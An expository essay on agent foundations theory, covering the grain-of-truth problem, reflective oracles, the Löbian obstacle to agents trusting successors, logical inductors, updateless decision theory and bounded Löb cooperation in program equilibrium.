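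The first reason narrows the problem more than it answers Foster and Young. Their theorem is about almost all payoffs in a continuous range, and a countable set is a negligible part of that range. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could choose O to suit the payoffs. But Ann's beliefs depend on O, so they would then depend on the exact size of the random changes to Ben's payoffs, which she isn't supposed to know. Both theorems remain true, and the new solution works because it changes their assumptions.

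### When the players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know their own payoffs. Without that assumption, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always plays heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds and Ben wins one third. Either could win every round by switching to the right response to the other's pattern. But each starts out nearly certain that departing from their own pattern will lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever tries anything else or discovers the mistake.

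Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. A player draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for that world for a while, and then draws again. Because the player sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses, it gets to test them. If all players do this, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1, even if they don't know at the start that other players exist.

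These players no longer always take the action that looks best given their current beliefs, which can do serious harm in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The theorem only covers how well each player responds from the situation it has reached, so a player that ruined its prospects early on can still count as playing a best response from then on. The theorem also guarantees little about how the players would behave in situations that never come up.

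### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can be uncertain about its own strategy as well as everyone else's. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will probably do later and picks the action that looks best now given that prediction. This is closer to how people plan, since they rarely know exactly which strategy they will follow. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, assuming that its actual strategy is among those it considers, but they didn't construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a class.

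But accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. The argument also required a technical condition on the agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues expected this condition to hold in all but a few exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For a suitable choice of the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple, they constructed a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never settles on the best strategy, even though it has a grain of truth. The same is true of any similar agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

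Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents with a single set of beliefs about whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. These agents use evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The main alternative, causal decision theory, considers only an action's effects.

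Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. A causal reasoner defects because its choice can't affect the other copy's. An evidential reasoner expects the other copy to make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that are identical but don't know it. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from a known distribution. In this example, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

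Suppose α is 0.2. The agents start by defecting. Being identical, they make the same move every round, which is stronger evidence for a copy than for an independent opponent. Let m be the probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m),

which is above one half once m falls below 0.25. From then on, both agents cooperate forever. If m never falls that far, they defect forever, and this is also an equilibrium. Cooperation therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favors it, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. The same reasoning is no help in matching pennies, where every gain for Ann is a loss for Ben.

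To give such agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Programs can query the inductor through an oracle that answers questions only about the inductor's forecasts. Unlike an ordinary reflective oracle, this one does not redistribute the probability lost to programs that never halt, so the forecasts keep their preference for simplicity. But programs can query it only a limited number of times for each output, so the agents must plan approximately and look only a limited number of steps ahead, though they can gradually look further and reduce their errors. An ordinary reflective oracle has no such limit and also works for agents with different priors.

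### The cost of sharing an oracle

Reflective oracles are at best limit-computable, so two players could each run a program that slowly approaches one, but neither would know how close its approximation was. In matching pennies, a small error can turn an exact tie into a definite preference, which the other player could learn to exploit.

No computable forecaster can learn every computable strategy, as the example of Ben running the forecaster showed. For players to be able to learn all of these strategies, they need an uncomputable forecaster, whether or not it uses a reflective oracle.

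The requirement that all players share one oracle is harder to assess. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about ties and programs that never stop. If Ann and Ben used different ones, Ben's strategy might be outside the class that Ann considers, and she would lose her grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A shared oracle is also easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, since only one agent needs the oracle.

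Relying on a shared oracle also assumes part of what the theorem was supposed to explain. Kalai and Lehrer wanted to show how players who start with separate beliefs could reach an equilibrium by learning. In the new solution, the players still have to learn which strategies the others are using, but O already fixes how their beliefs about one another fit together, including the probabilities with which each player breaks ties. The solution shows that mutual prediction is consistent, but it doesn't explain how separate agents would come to share the oracle that makes it consistent.

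### A barrier or a missing idea

People had reason to think the grain-of-truth problem might have no solution. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, it took 22 years to find the first nontrivial class, and the impossibility theorems proved in the meantime suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's condition was difficult or impossible to meet. The eventual solution is good evidence against an absolute barrier. Nachbar's four conditions are incompatible, but players can still learn, respond well and reach an equilibrium if purity is dropped.

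The long delay is weak evidence that the problem was deep, because the construction's main mathematical tools, Kleene's recursion theorem and Ky Fan's fixed-point theorem, date from 1938 and 1952. The missing piece was the idea of a reflective oracle. Two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper worked at MIRI, so the idea came at least partly from the research on self-reference that critics considered a strange place to start. This history supports both MIRI's view that the paradoxes were worth studying and the critics' view that a better formalism can remove an obstacle that looked fundamental.

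The remaining question is whether the shared oracle can be avoided. It could be if there is a large class of strategies that players can carry out with limited computing power, that contains nearly best responses to beliefs about the class, and that lets players learn to predict each other without any common device. The class would have to leave out some computable strategies, but it could still be far richer than the one in the prisoner's dilemma example. A proof that players without a common oracle, or something equivalent, must fail to learn in some simple game would show that the oracle can't always be avoided. Wyeth and colleagues list as open the related question of whether reflective oracles are central to every solution of the grain-of-truth problem or only to the first one found.

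## Whether an agent can trust successors that reason as it does

An agent with a reflective oracle could look up what its successor will do, just as Ann and Ben look up each other's moves. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with his research, that this wouldn't solve the problem of trust, because the hard case is a successor whose choices the agent can't foresee. To handle that case, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required an agent to approve its successor on general grounds, without working out the successor's particular actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

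### The Löbian obstacle step by step

Take an agent A that uses a proof system T at least as strong as PA. For any action a, let Safe(a) be the sentence "doing a either achieves the goal or changes nothing important". A does a only when it has found a proof of Safe(a) in T. Now A considers building B, which has the same rule and the same T. Building B is itself an action, so A needs a proof that it is safe. The natural proof has three lines:

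1. B does an action a only if □Safe(a). A can prove this by reading B's code.
2. For every action a open to B, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
3. So whatever B does is safe, and building B is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If B is physically able to flood the building, A would have to prove that flooding it is safe, even though B would never find such a proof and so would never flood it. Checking B's actions one at a time instead would break the Vingean principle. If line 2 is added to T as an axiom, T proves Safe(a) for every action, including the flood, so both agents may take any action.

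### Successors with weaker systems

A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₉, so it can approve that successor. The T₉ agent can approve a T₈ agent, and so on down to T₀. The T₀ agent uses plain PA and can't prove PA sound, so it can't approve another successor, and the sequence ends after ten successors.

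Starting at level one million gives a million successors. An agent can also start with a system T_ω that contains all the finite levels. It can then approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before. Mathematicians number the higher infinite levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line of successors always ends.

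The successors also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height and that whatever PA proves is true. A T₁ agent that approves a T₀ successor therefore hands its work to an agent that can't prove this theorem.

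One might try to loosen the test instead. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable:

Acc(a) ↔ Safe(a) ∨ □Acc(a).

The diagonal lemma provides such a definition, and □Acc(a) → Acc(a) follows directly from it, so A can now rely on B's proofs. But that implication is also the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves Acc(a) for every a, including the flood.

### A descent that never ends

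Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each proves the next one sound. The simplest version, in which the systems differ only in their numbering, fails. T₀ can prove that raising every system's number in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ proves T₁ sound, it can then prove itself sound, which makes it inconsistent.

They blocked this step by attaching a condition to the axiom. For every sentence φ, Tₙ contains PA and the axiom

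ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provable in Tₙ₊₁, and ψ(n) says that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. For any particular n, PA can confirm ψ(n) by decoding the number and looking. An agent using Tₙ can therefore approve a successor using Tₙ₊₁, and this can go on forever without any of the agents falling below PA. PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so the renumbering trick no longer works.

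The cost is a false belief. Let Z be the sentence that ZF is consistent.

1. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ disproves Z.
2. Tₙ includes PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ disproves Z.
3. Within Tₙ, assume Z. Then ψ(n) holds, the axiom applies, and Z is false.
4. So Tₙ disproves Z.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that every Tₙ disproves Z, then every Tₙ disproves Z". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every Tₙ disproves Z. Every agent in the sequence then believes that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

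Fallenstein described a better sequence in 2013, in which each system proves only that the next is consistent. All of these systems are sound, and consistency is enough for some purposes. Suppose the next system proves that no disaster will ever happen in a world that PA can simulate. If a disaster did happen at step 500, PA could prove that it did, and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system that includes PA therefore can't be wrong about this. It can be wrong when it proves that something good will eventually happen, because no finite number of steps can refute that. Fallenstein's agents can therefore rely on their successors' proofs that something bad will never happen, but not on their proofs that a goal will eventually be achieved.

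### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein also devised parametric polymorphism, the other repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. It adds to the language a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the agent can't identify. It also adds the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose that A and B both act only on a proof that an action causes no disaster for κ steps. A can approve B as follows:

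1. B does an action only if the system proves that it causes no disaster for κ steps.
2. If κ is greater than 0, then by the axiom the action causes no disaster for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building B takes one step, which A can check directly.
4. So building B causes no disaster for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.
5. If κ is 0, the claim covers no steps and is trivially true.

A has now approved B by the same test that B will apply to its own successor, so the approvals can continue indefinitely.

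The new axiom is also harmless, because it is true for every value of κ. It is trivially true when κ is 0. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then whatever the system proves is also true when κ is n, which makes the new axiom true when κ is n + 1. Someone reasoning from outside the system can therefore set κ as high as they like and conclude that the agents avoid disaster for that long.

The agents themselves can't draw this conclusion, because they can't prove that κ is not 0. It is also hard to say what κ means to them, since nothing in their world corresponds to it and it seems to be there only to make the proof work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both repairs as proofs that the obstacle can be avoided, and did not suggest that a sensible agent would have such beliefs.

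### Comparing a successor with oneself

A neater approach requires an agent to prove less. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a short post from 2017, considers a program X that must decide whether to accept another program Y as its successor. X loses if it accepts a program that goes on to lose. Under the proposed rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts a copy of itself, since a program can't lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts any program that PA proves to be a winner.

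If PA is sound, we can show by induction that X never loses. X can't lose in one step, so Y can't either. X loses by way of Y one step later than Y does, so X can't lose in two steps, which means Y can't either, and so on. X doesn't have to make this argument or assume that PA is sound. It only makes sure that it isn't moving closer to losing, without ever concluding that it is safe.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a similar approach to the same problem. Its program accepts a successor based on a proof that safety proofs will exist later, rather than a proof of safety. The existence of a proof guarantees safety only if the proof system is sound, so here too someone outside the system has to infer safety from the existence of proofs.

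These programs have a very simple task, and Löb's theorem does not obstruct them because they only need to avoid losing. Still, they support Rogers's suggestion that the usual definition of trust is too strong.

### Systems that prove their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard took a different approach by weakening arithmetic. Unlike PA, his systems don't prove that any two numbers have a product, and they treat subtraction and division, rather than multiplication, as basic. They can still describe proofs, but they can't construct the self-referential sentences that Gödel's and Löb's theorems require, and some of them prove their own consistency.

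An agent that uses such a system gives up a basic fact about multiplication and still doesn't get everything it needs. To use its successor's proofs, it has to infer "this is true" from "the successor has proved this". In PA, consistency is enough for this inference when the claim is that no disaster will occur, but the argument relies on PA being able to verify a disaster at any step, however late. A system that can't prove that large products exist may not be able to do this.

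The mathematician Nik Weaver kept full arithmetic and added a notion of which sentences one may assert. The logic governing this notion doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. His systems verify their own soundness in a certain sense, but they can't rule out that a contradiction is assertible, so the gap between proof and truth remains in a different form.

### The agents who never press the button

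Avoiding the Löbian obstacle is not enough, because an agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose that agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on each act on one day. Somebody must press a button, and any day will do. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later one will. Give them the first endless sequence of systems, in which Tₙ vouches for everything Tₙ₊₁ proves. A₀ reasons as follows:

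1. Tomorrow, A₁ will either press the button or not.
2. If it doesn't, it has proved that a later agent will. Its proofs are right, so a later agent will.
3. Either way, somebody will press the button after today.

So A₀ doesn't press the button. A₁ and every later agent reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox from *Embedded Agency*. All the agents have proved something false, but no contradiction ever appears, because on any given day the button may still be pressed later. Their belief that set theory is inconsistent has the same form. They are sure a contradiction exists somewhere, and no search ever shows them wrong.

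Fallenstein's two systems avoid the paradox. In her sequence, A₀ knows only that A₁'s system is consistent, and a consistent system may be wrong about what will happen eventually. Step 2 therefore fails, and A₀ presses the button. In the system with κ, step 2 works only if κ is greater than 0, which A₀ can't prove, so A₀ presses the button here too. This is safe, but it means these agents can't leave an open-ended task to a successor unless they can see directly how it will carry out the task.

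A deadline helps because waiting until day 30 would refute any false proof that somebody will press the button by then. A consistent system that includes PA therefore can't prove a false claim about whether this will happen. In Fallenstein's sequence the first thirty agents can all wait, but A₃₀ has no later agent to rely on, so it presses the button at the last opportunity.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

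Löb's theorem is about proof. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski recounts in *Understanding Trust*. This raised the hope that an agent that couldn't prove itself sound could still assign a high probability to being sound. The agent would first need consistent beliefs about its own probabilities.

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence φ, and let the system's language include P itself. The system can't know all its probabilities exactly, because of sentences like Christiano's "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Call that sentence G, so that G states that P(G) < 1/2. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that a slightly weaker kind of self-knowledge is possible:

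if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions. This forces P(G) to be exactly 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that too, and P(G) would be 0. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower limits around 1/2, but it assigns only probability 1/2 to the statement that P(G) is below 1/2. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in the same way, and the existence proofs use the same kind of fixed-point theorem.

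Such a system is not computable. It also may not have reason to rely on its own probabilities, even though it knows them. To rely on them, it should give φ a probability of at least p, supposing that P(φ) is at least p. This fails for G, because if P(G) is at least 1/2, G is false and has probability 0 on that supposition. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no account of an agent that makes decisions using this principle, and in 2014 Fallenstein found that a version of the procrastination paradox also arises with probabilities.

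### What logical inductors can say about their future beliefs

Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, do have a theorem about trust. They are computable, though far too slow to use. A logical inductor works like a market. It gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices every day. Many simple programs trade at these prices, which the inductor sets so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

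Suppose a statement says that a certain digit of π is 7, and the digit is too far along to compute today. The price today should be about 0.1. By some later day m, the inductor may have computed the digit, so the price will be near 0 or near 1. The theorem says roughly that

Eₙ[φ · C] ≥ p · Eₙ[C], with an error that goes to zero as n grows.

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. C is 1 if the price of φ on day m is clearly above p, 0 if it is p or less, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above p. So if the inductor supposes that the later price of φ will be above p, it already gives φ a probability of at least about p. If it kept failing to do so, a trader could profit from the difference. C has to change gradually because a sharp cutoff could fail for a sentence like G.

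This is much closer to ordinary self-trust than anything a proof system offers. The inductor defers to its future opinion without knowing what that opinion will be, as the Vingean principle requires. However, approving a successor's actions requires more than this deference.

The theorem only describes long-run behavior. Demski and his co-authors point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent also has to compare actions whose values may differ by less than the error. If the agent will make infinitely many choices and its total utility is bounded in the usual way, later choices matter less and less, so an error that shrinks to zero may still be large enough to reverse them. Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result for logical inductors that deals with this by rescaling utility at each turn so that the current choice always matters, but the result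 assumes that certain errors shrink at a known rate.

An agent also has to consider what would happen under policies it may not adopt. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* derives approval of a future expected-utility maximizer from four assumptions. One is that the agent can trust its future beliefs even conditionally. The post calls this "emphatically false in general", though it may hold under a special condition, which the post guesses logical inductors are likely to meet in the limit.

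### Tiling without proofs

By 2024 Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought that results about probabilities could be strong enough, and that their solutions looked much less suspicious. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport for that year's ILIAD conference, is about agents that maximize expected utility. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

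Many agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses, since paying is now a pure loss. If it could modify itself before the toss, it would therefore turn itself into an agent that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the reason for this change by recommending whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything.

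In one version of the theory, the agent picks a complete policy, covering every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and his co-authors proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment is fair, meaning that only the agent's behavior affects its success. The proof takes one line, because any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. But they found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decision to trust.

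The other version decides on each action when the time comes, which is more realistic but causes coordination problems. Suppose you offer an agent a red button and a green one, then erase its memory and offer them again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other self to press red will also press red, although it would earn more by committing to green for both choices in advance.

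Their main theorem gives conditions under which this kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. For example, if a robot of this kind could rewire itself now so that it takes a certain action later, it wouldn't strictly prefer to do so under those conditions.

1. The rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and then taking that later action anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
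2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action now, given only that the later action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. The later action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that will look best by itself when the time comes.
5. The robot knows that it will take whichever action looks best then. So the assumption about the later action adds nothing, and the rewiring is worth no more than the best action it could take now without rewiring.

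In this theorem, unlike the single-calculation theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self will decide without knowing what it will decide. The fourth line is an assumption that excludes cases like the two buttons. The theorem also covers only self-modifications that change the agent's response to one observation, and it doesn't rule out that an indifferent agent will modify itself.

The third line, which troubled them most, requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also needs expectations about expectations. A system like the one Christiano and his colleagues built could handle these, but it is not computable.

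They would like to use logical inductors instead, but updateless decision theory acts on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary. The agent must learn from its own thinking without becoming an ordinary agent that refuses to pay. Their example is a biased coin that you see tossed several times before the predictor plays its game. If the predictor asks what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them, and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses. They want an agent to treat the results of its own computations in the same way, but they don't yet know what should count as an observation when the agent has only been thinking, and the resulting theorem is still a conjecture.

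### From exact knowledge to average error

Demski's *Communication & Trust*, written for ILIAD 2025, drops the earlier paper's artificial assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In the new paper, the agent believes that any action has some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. According to his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the work began with Garrabrant's idea of letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times, with help from the AI model Claude 4. He regards the result as an incremental improvement.

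*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript, revisits the troublesome third line of the 2024 proof. It first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. The other steps don't amplify this error, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and tests different recommendations by comparing the promised rewards with those it receives. This agent's average error over all rounds goes to zero.

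The agent's average error can go to zero even if it never stops making serious errors. For example, if it makes one in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it makes only seven in the first million rounds. But a single error can do lasting harm if it is a bad self-modification that can't be reversed. When the best choice is better than the others by a definite margin, the manuscript shows that the agent makes the best choice in nearly every round. This guarantee is stronger but still allows rare mistakes.

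The manuscript also gives three possible replacements for the coordination assumption. The first is that the agent's choice in one situation is statistically independent of its choice in another. The second is that the agent settles for an arrangement in which its usual action is best whatever it does elsewhere, which can mean missing the best arrangement overall. The third is that the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It can do this without modifying itself, because the fairness assumption lets it test the imitation instead. But each combination must have a fixed average reward, and an agent that acts only once can't explore.

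### Do the costs shrink?

Among the proof-based repairs, the one that makes each successor weaker eventually runs out of successors, while the endless sequence never does. Fallenstein's version of the endless sequence also removes the false belief about set theory, but her agents still can't rely on a successor's proof that something will happen eventually. This limitation is probably unavoidable for agents of this type. The button argument applies to any endless line of agents that accept such proofs from one another and wait whenever they have one, so a cleverer proof system wouldn't help. The limitation is also fairly small, since much can be done with deadlines instead.

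These drawbacks are harder to compare with those of the probabilistic results, which rest on different assumptions and guarantee less. The probabilistic results don't require exact knowledge of later choices, only an error that vanishes on average. But they do require repeated decisions and an environment that stays the same, which the proof-based agents did not need. No one has proved that these conditions are necessary. They look more like the first assumptions that made a proof work. If so, Demski's preference for this approach is reasonable.

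Some people would avoid this problem by never letting the agent change its basic way of learning. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested building powerful systems around a fixed learning algorithm. Demski answered that nobody knows how to rule out that such an algorithm will produce agents inside itself with their own views on self-improvement. An agent with a fixed learning algorithm also still has to trust its later self. A participant in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* noted that a sophisticated agent should gather information because it expects to make better decisions afterward, which is already a judgment about how its later self will reason.

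The research started with the case of an agent building a separate successor, as when Fallenstein's AI number 999,999 builds the millionth, and that case is still unresolved. In both the 2024 theorem and the later manuscript, the agent considers changing one of its own responses, and the manuscript's proof depends on the agent and its modified version using the same set of prices. If the successor is a separate machine with its own logical inductor, there are two sets of prices, and the manuscript leaves open how the agent should weigh the successor's prices against its own.

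## Whether limits on time and proof length remove the problem

Limits on time and proof length remove some of the impossibility results but not all of them. An agent that meets the Löbian obstacle may search through proofs of any length, and the programs in Turing's theorem may run forever, but real agents can do neither. Some questions can be answered once they are made finite. For example, a computer can settle any question about the first million steps of a program by running it for a million steps. Other impossibility results survive in a finite form, in which "no proof exists" becomes "no proof exists that is short enough for the agent to use".

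### Rice's theorem and program analysis

Steinhardt's evidence that the theorems seldom matter came from program analysis, where people prove facts about programs every day despite Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as outputting 1 when given 0. It says that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can always decide correctly which ones have it. The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a program R could decide this, and let X be a program with the property and Y a program without it. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program runs R on its own code, then behaves like Y if R answers yes and like X if R answers no, so R is wrong about that program.

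Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the property of stopping within a million steps, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. It also doesn't prevent anyone from deciding a property for a restricted set of programs, or from answering "don't know" in the hard cases. Analysts use all three approaches. The programming-language researcher who objected to Steinhardt in 2013 explained that many programs are designed either to stop or to run forever. The difficult ones are usually programs whose stopping depends on whether some other program stops. For these, researchers set a hard limit on the number of repetitions or look for a manageable subclass.

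A checker that may answer "don't know" will miss some good programs. Moser and colleagues show that a gate misses infinitely many improvements if it accepts an update only with a proof, in a sound proof system, that the update is an improvement. In their setting, an improvement outputs 1 on a fixed input where the present system doesn't. The present system may fail to output 1 because it runs forever, and watching it run can never confirm this, so no program can list all the improvements. But a program can list every update the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to this list would produce a list of all the improvements, which is impossible. Such a gate can still accept enough improvements to make steady progress.

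### Why the Löbian obstacle is a different problem

Fallenstein thought that anyone familiar with Rice's theorem already knew all this. She gave the diagonal argument against Steinhardt's test, which asked whether a new method of choosing actions would eventually do better than the old one. A new method could run the test on itself, copy the old method if the result was positive, and use a better one if it was negative. She considered this harmless because some programs can still verify that a new method will eventually do better, for an interesting class of such methods, for example by searching for a proof in set theory. She admitted that at a workshop she had briefly hoped to make progress by getting around undecidability, until Christiano convinced her that the hope was unfounded.

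Undecidability limits an agent that has to judge every program, but an agent designing its own successor can avoid the programs it can't judge. The Löbian obstacle is harder to avoid because it affects the successors the agent would most like to build, those that reason as it does. If the agent answers "don't know" about all of them, it makes no mistake but can't build any of them. Answering "don't know", the analysts' best technique, is therefore not much help here, and it remains to be seen whether limiting the length of proofs does better.

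### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Let S be a proof system such as PA, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols. For any particular φ and k, S can prove □ₖφ → φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then S proves φ, and the implication follows. If φ has no such proof, S can prove ¬□ₖφ by checking every string of at most k symbols, and the implication again follows. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop an agent from trusting a successor that uses only proofs of at most k symbols.

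The difficulty is now the argument's length. Going through all those strings takes far more than k symbols, so an agent with the same limit as its successor can't complete the argument. An agent with a much higher limit can, but then each successor needs a lower limit than the agent that built it, and the line of successors ends, as it did when each one used a weaker proof system.

One short argument that covered every k at once would solve this. Critch (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, proved a theorem about what follows if such an argument exists. A convenient form of it is this:

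**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let φ[k] be a statement that may mention the number k. If S proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k above some number, then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof in S of at most k symbols.

An agent can thus have a general argument for trusting short proofs of a statement only if, for large k, the statement has a short proof anyway. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) gives verification software and theorem provers as examples of systems the theorem covers. Pavel Pudlák had earlier studied statements that no short proof of a contradiction exists. Critch writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that these results were nearly enough, but that he wanted to apply the theorem to programs that refer to the length of proofs about them. The statement φ must therefore be able to mention k.

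The proof resembles that of Löb's original theorem but also keeps track of proof lengths. Let g(k) be a limit much smaller than k, such as a fixed power of log k. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L[k] that amounts to "if L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then φ[k]".

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can check that proof, and the record of the check is itself a proof in S that L[k] has a short proof.
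2. Put the two proofs together. L[k] says that φ[k] holds if L[k] has a short proof, and it has one, so the result is a proof of φ[k]. If checking isn't too expensive, its length is below k.
3. By the hypothesis of the theorem, φ[k] is then true. So if L[k] has a short proof, φ[k] holds, which is exactly what L[k] amounts to.
4. This argument is the same for every large k. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to write k down, which takes about log k digits. L[k] therefore does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
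5. By lines 1 and 2, φ[k] has a proof of fewer than k symbols.

A length limit would block the argument only if checking a proof took vastly more symbols than the proof itself. Critch assumed that the number of symbols needed grows in proportion to the length of the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound for a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions in a game. In that system, the number is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. The argument still works under this bound because it only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k.

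### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

The theorem has been an obstacle so far, but it can also be useful. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code first. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can then be an equilibrium. For example, both players can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Levine points out that this program defects against an opponent that behaves identically but whose code is formatted differently.

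FairBot instead bases its choice on its opponent's behavior. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. Its behavior against a copy of itself is harder to work out. Whether each copy finds a proof seems to depend on whether the other does, so one might expect both searches to fail.

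Researchers at MIRI used Löb's theorem to show that the copies cooperate, but their programs could search through infinitely many proofs. When MIRI announced Critch's result, it acknowledged that some readers had worried that not everything would carry over to finite computations. Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Let φ[k] be the statement that this program cooperates with its copy. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, so φ[k] is true. S can prove this implication for every k from the program's code. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for every sufficiently large k, so both programs find it and cooperate.

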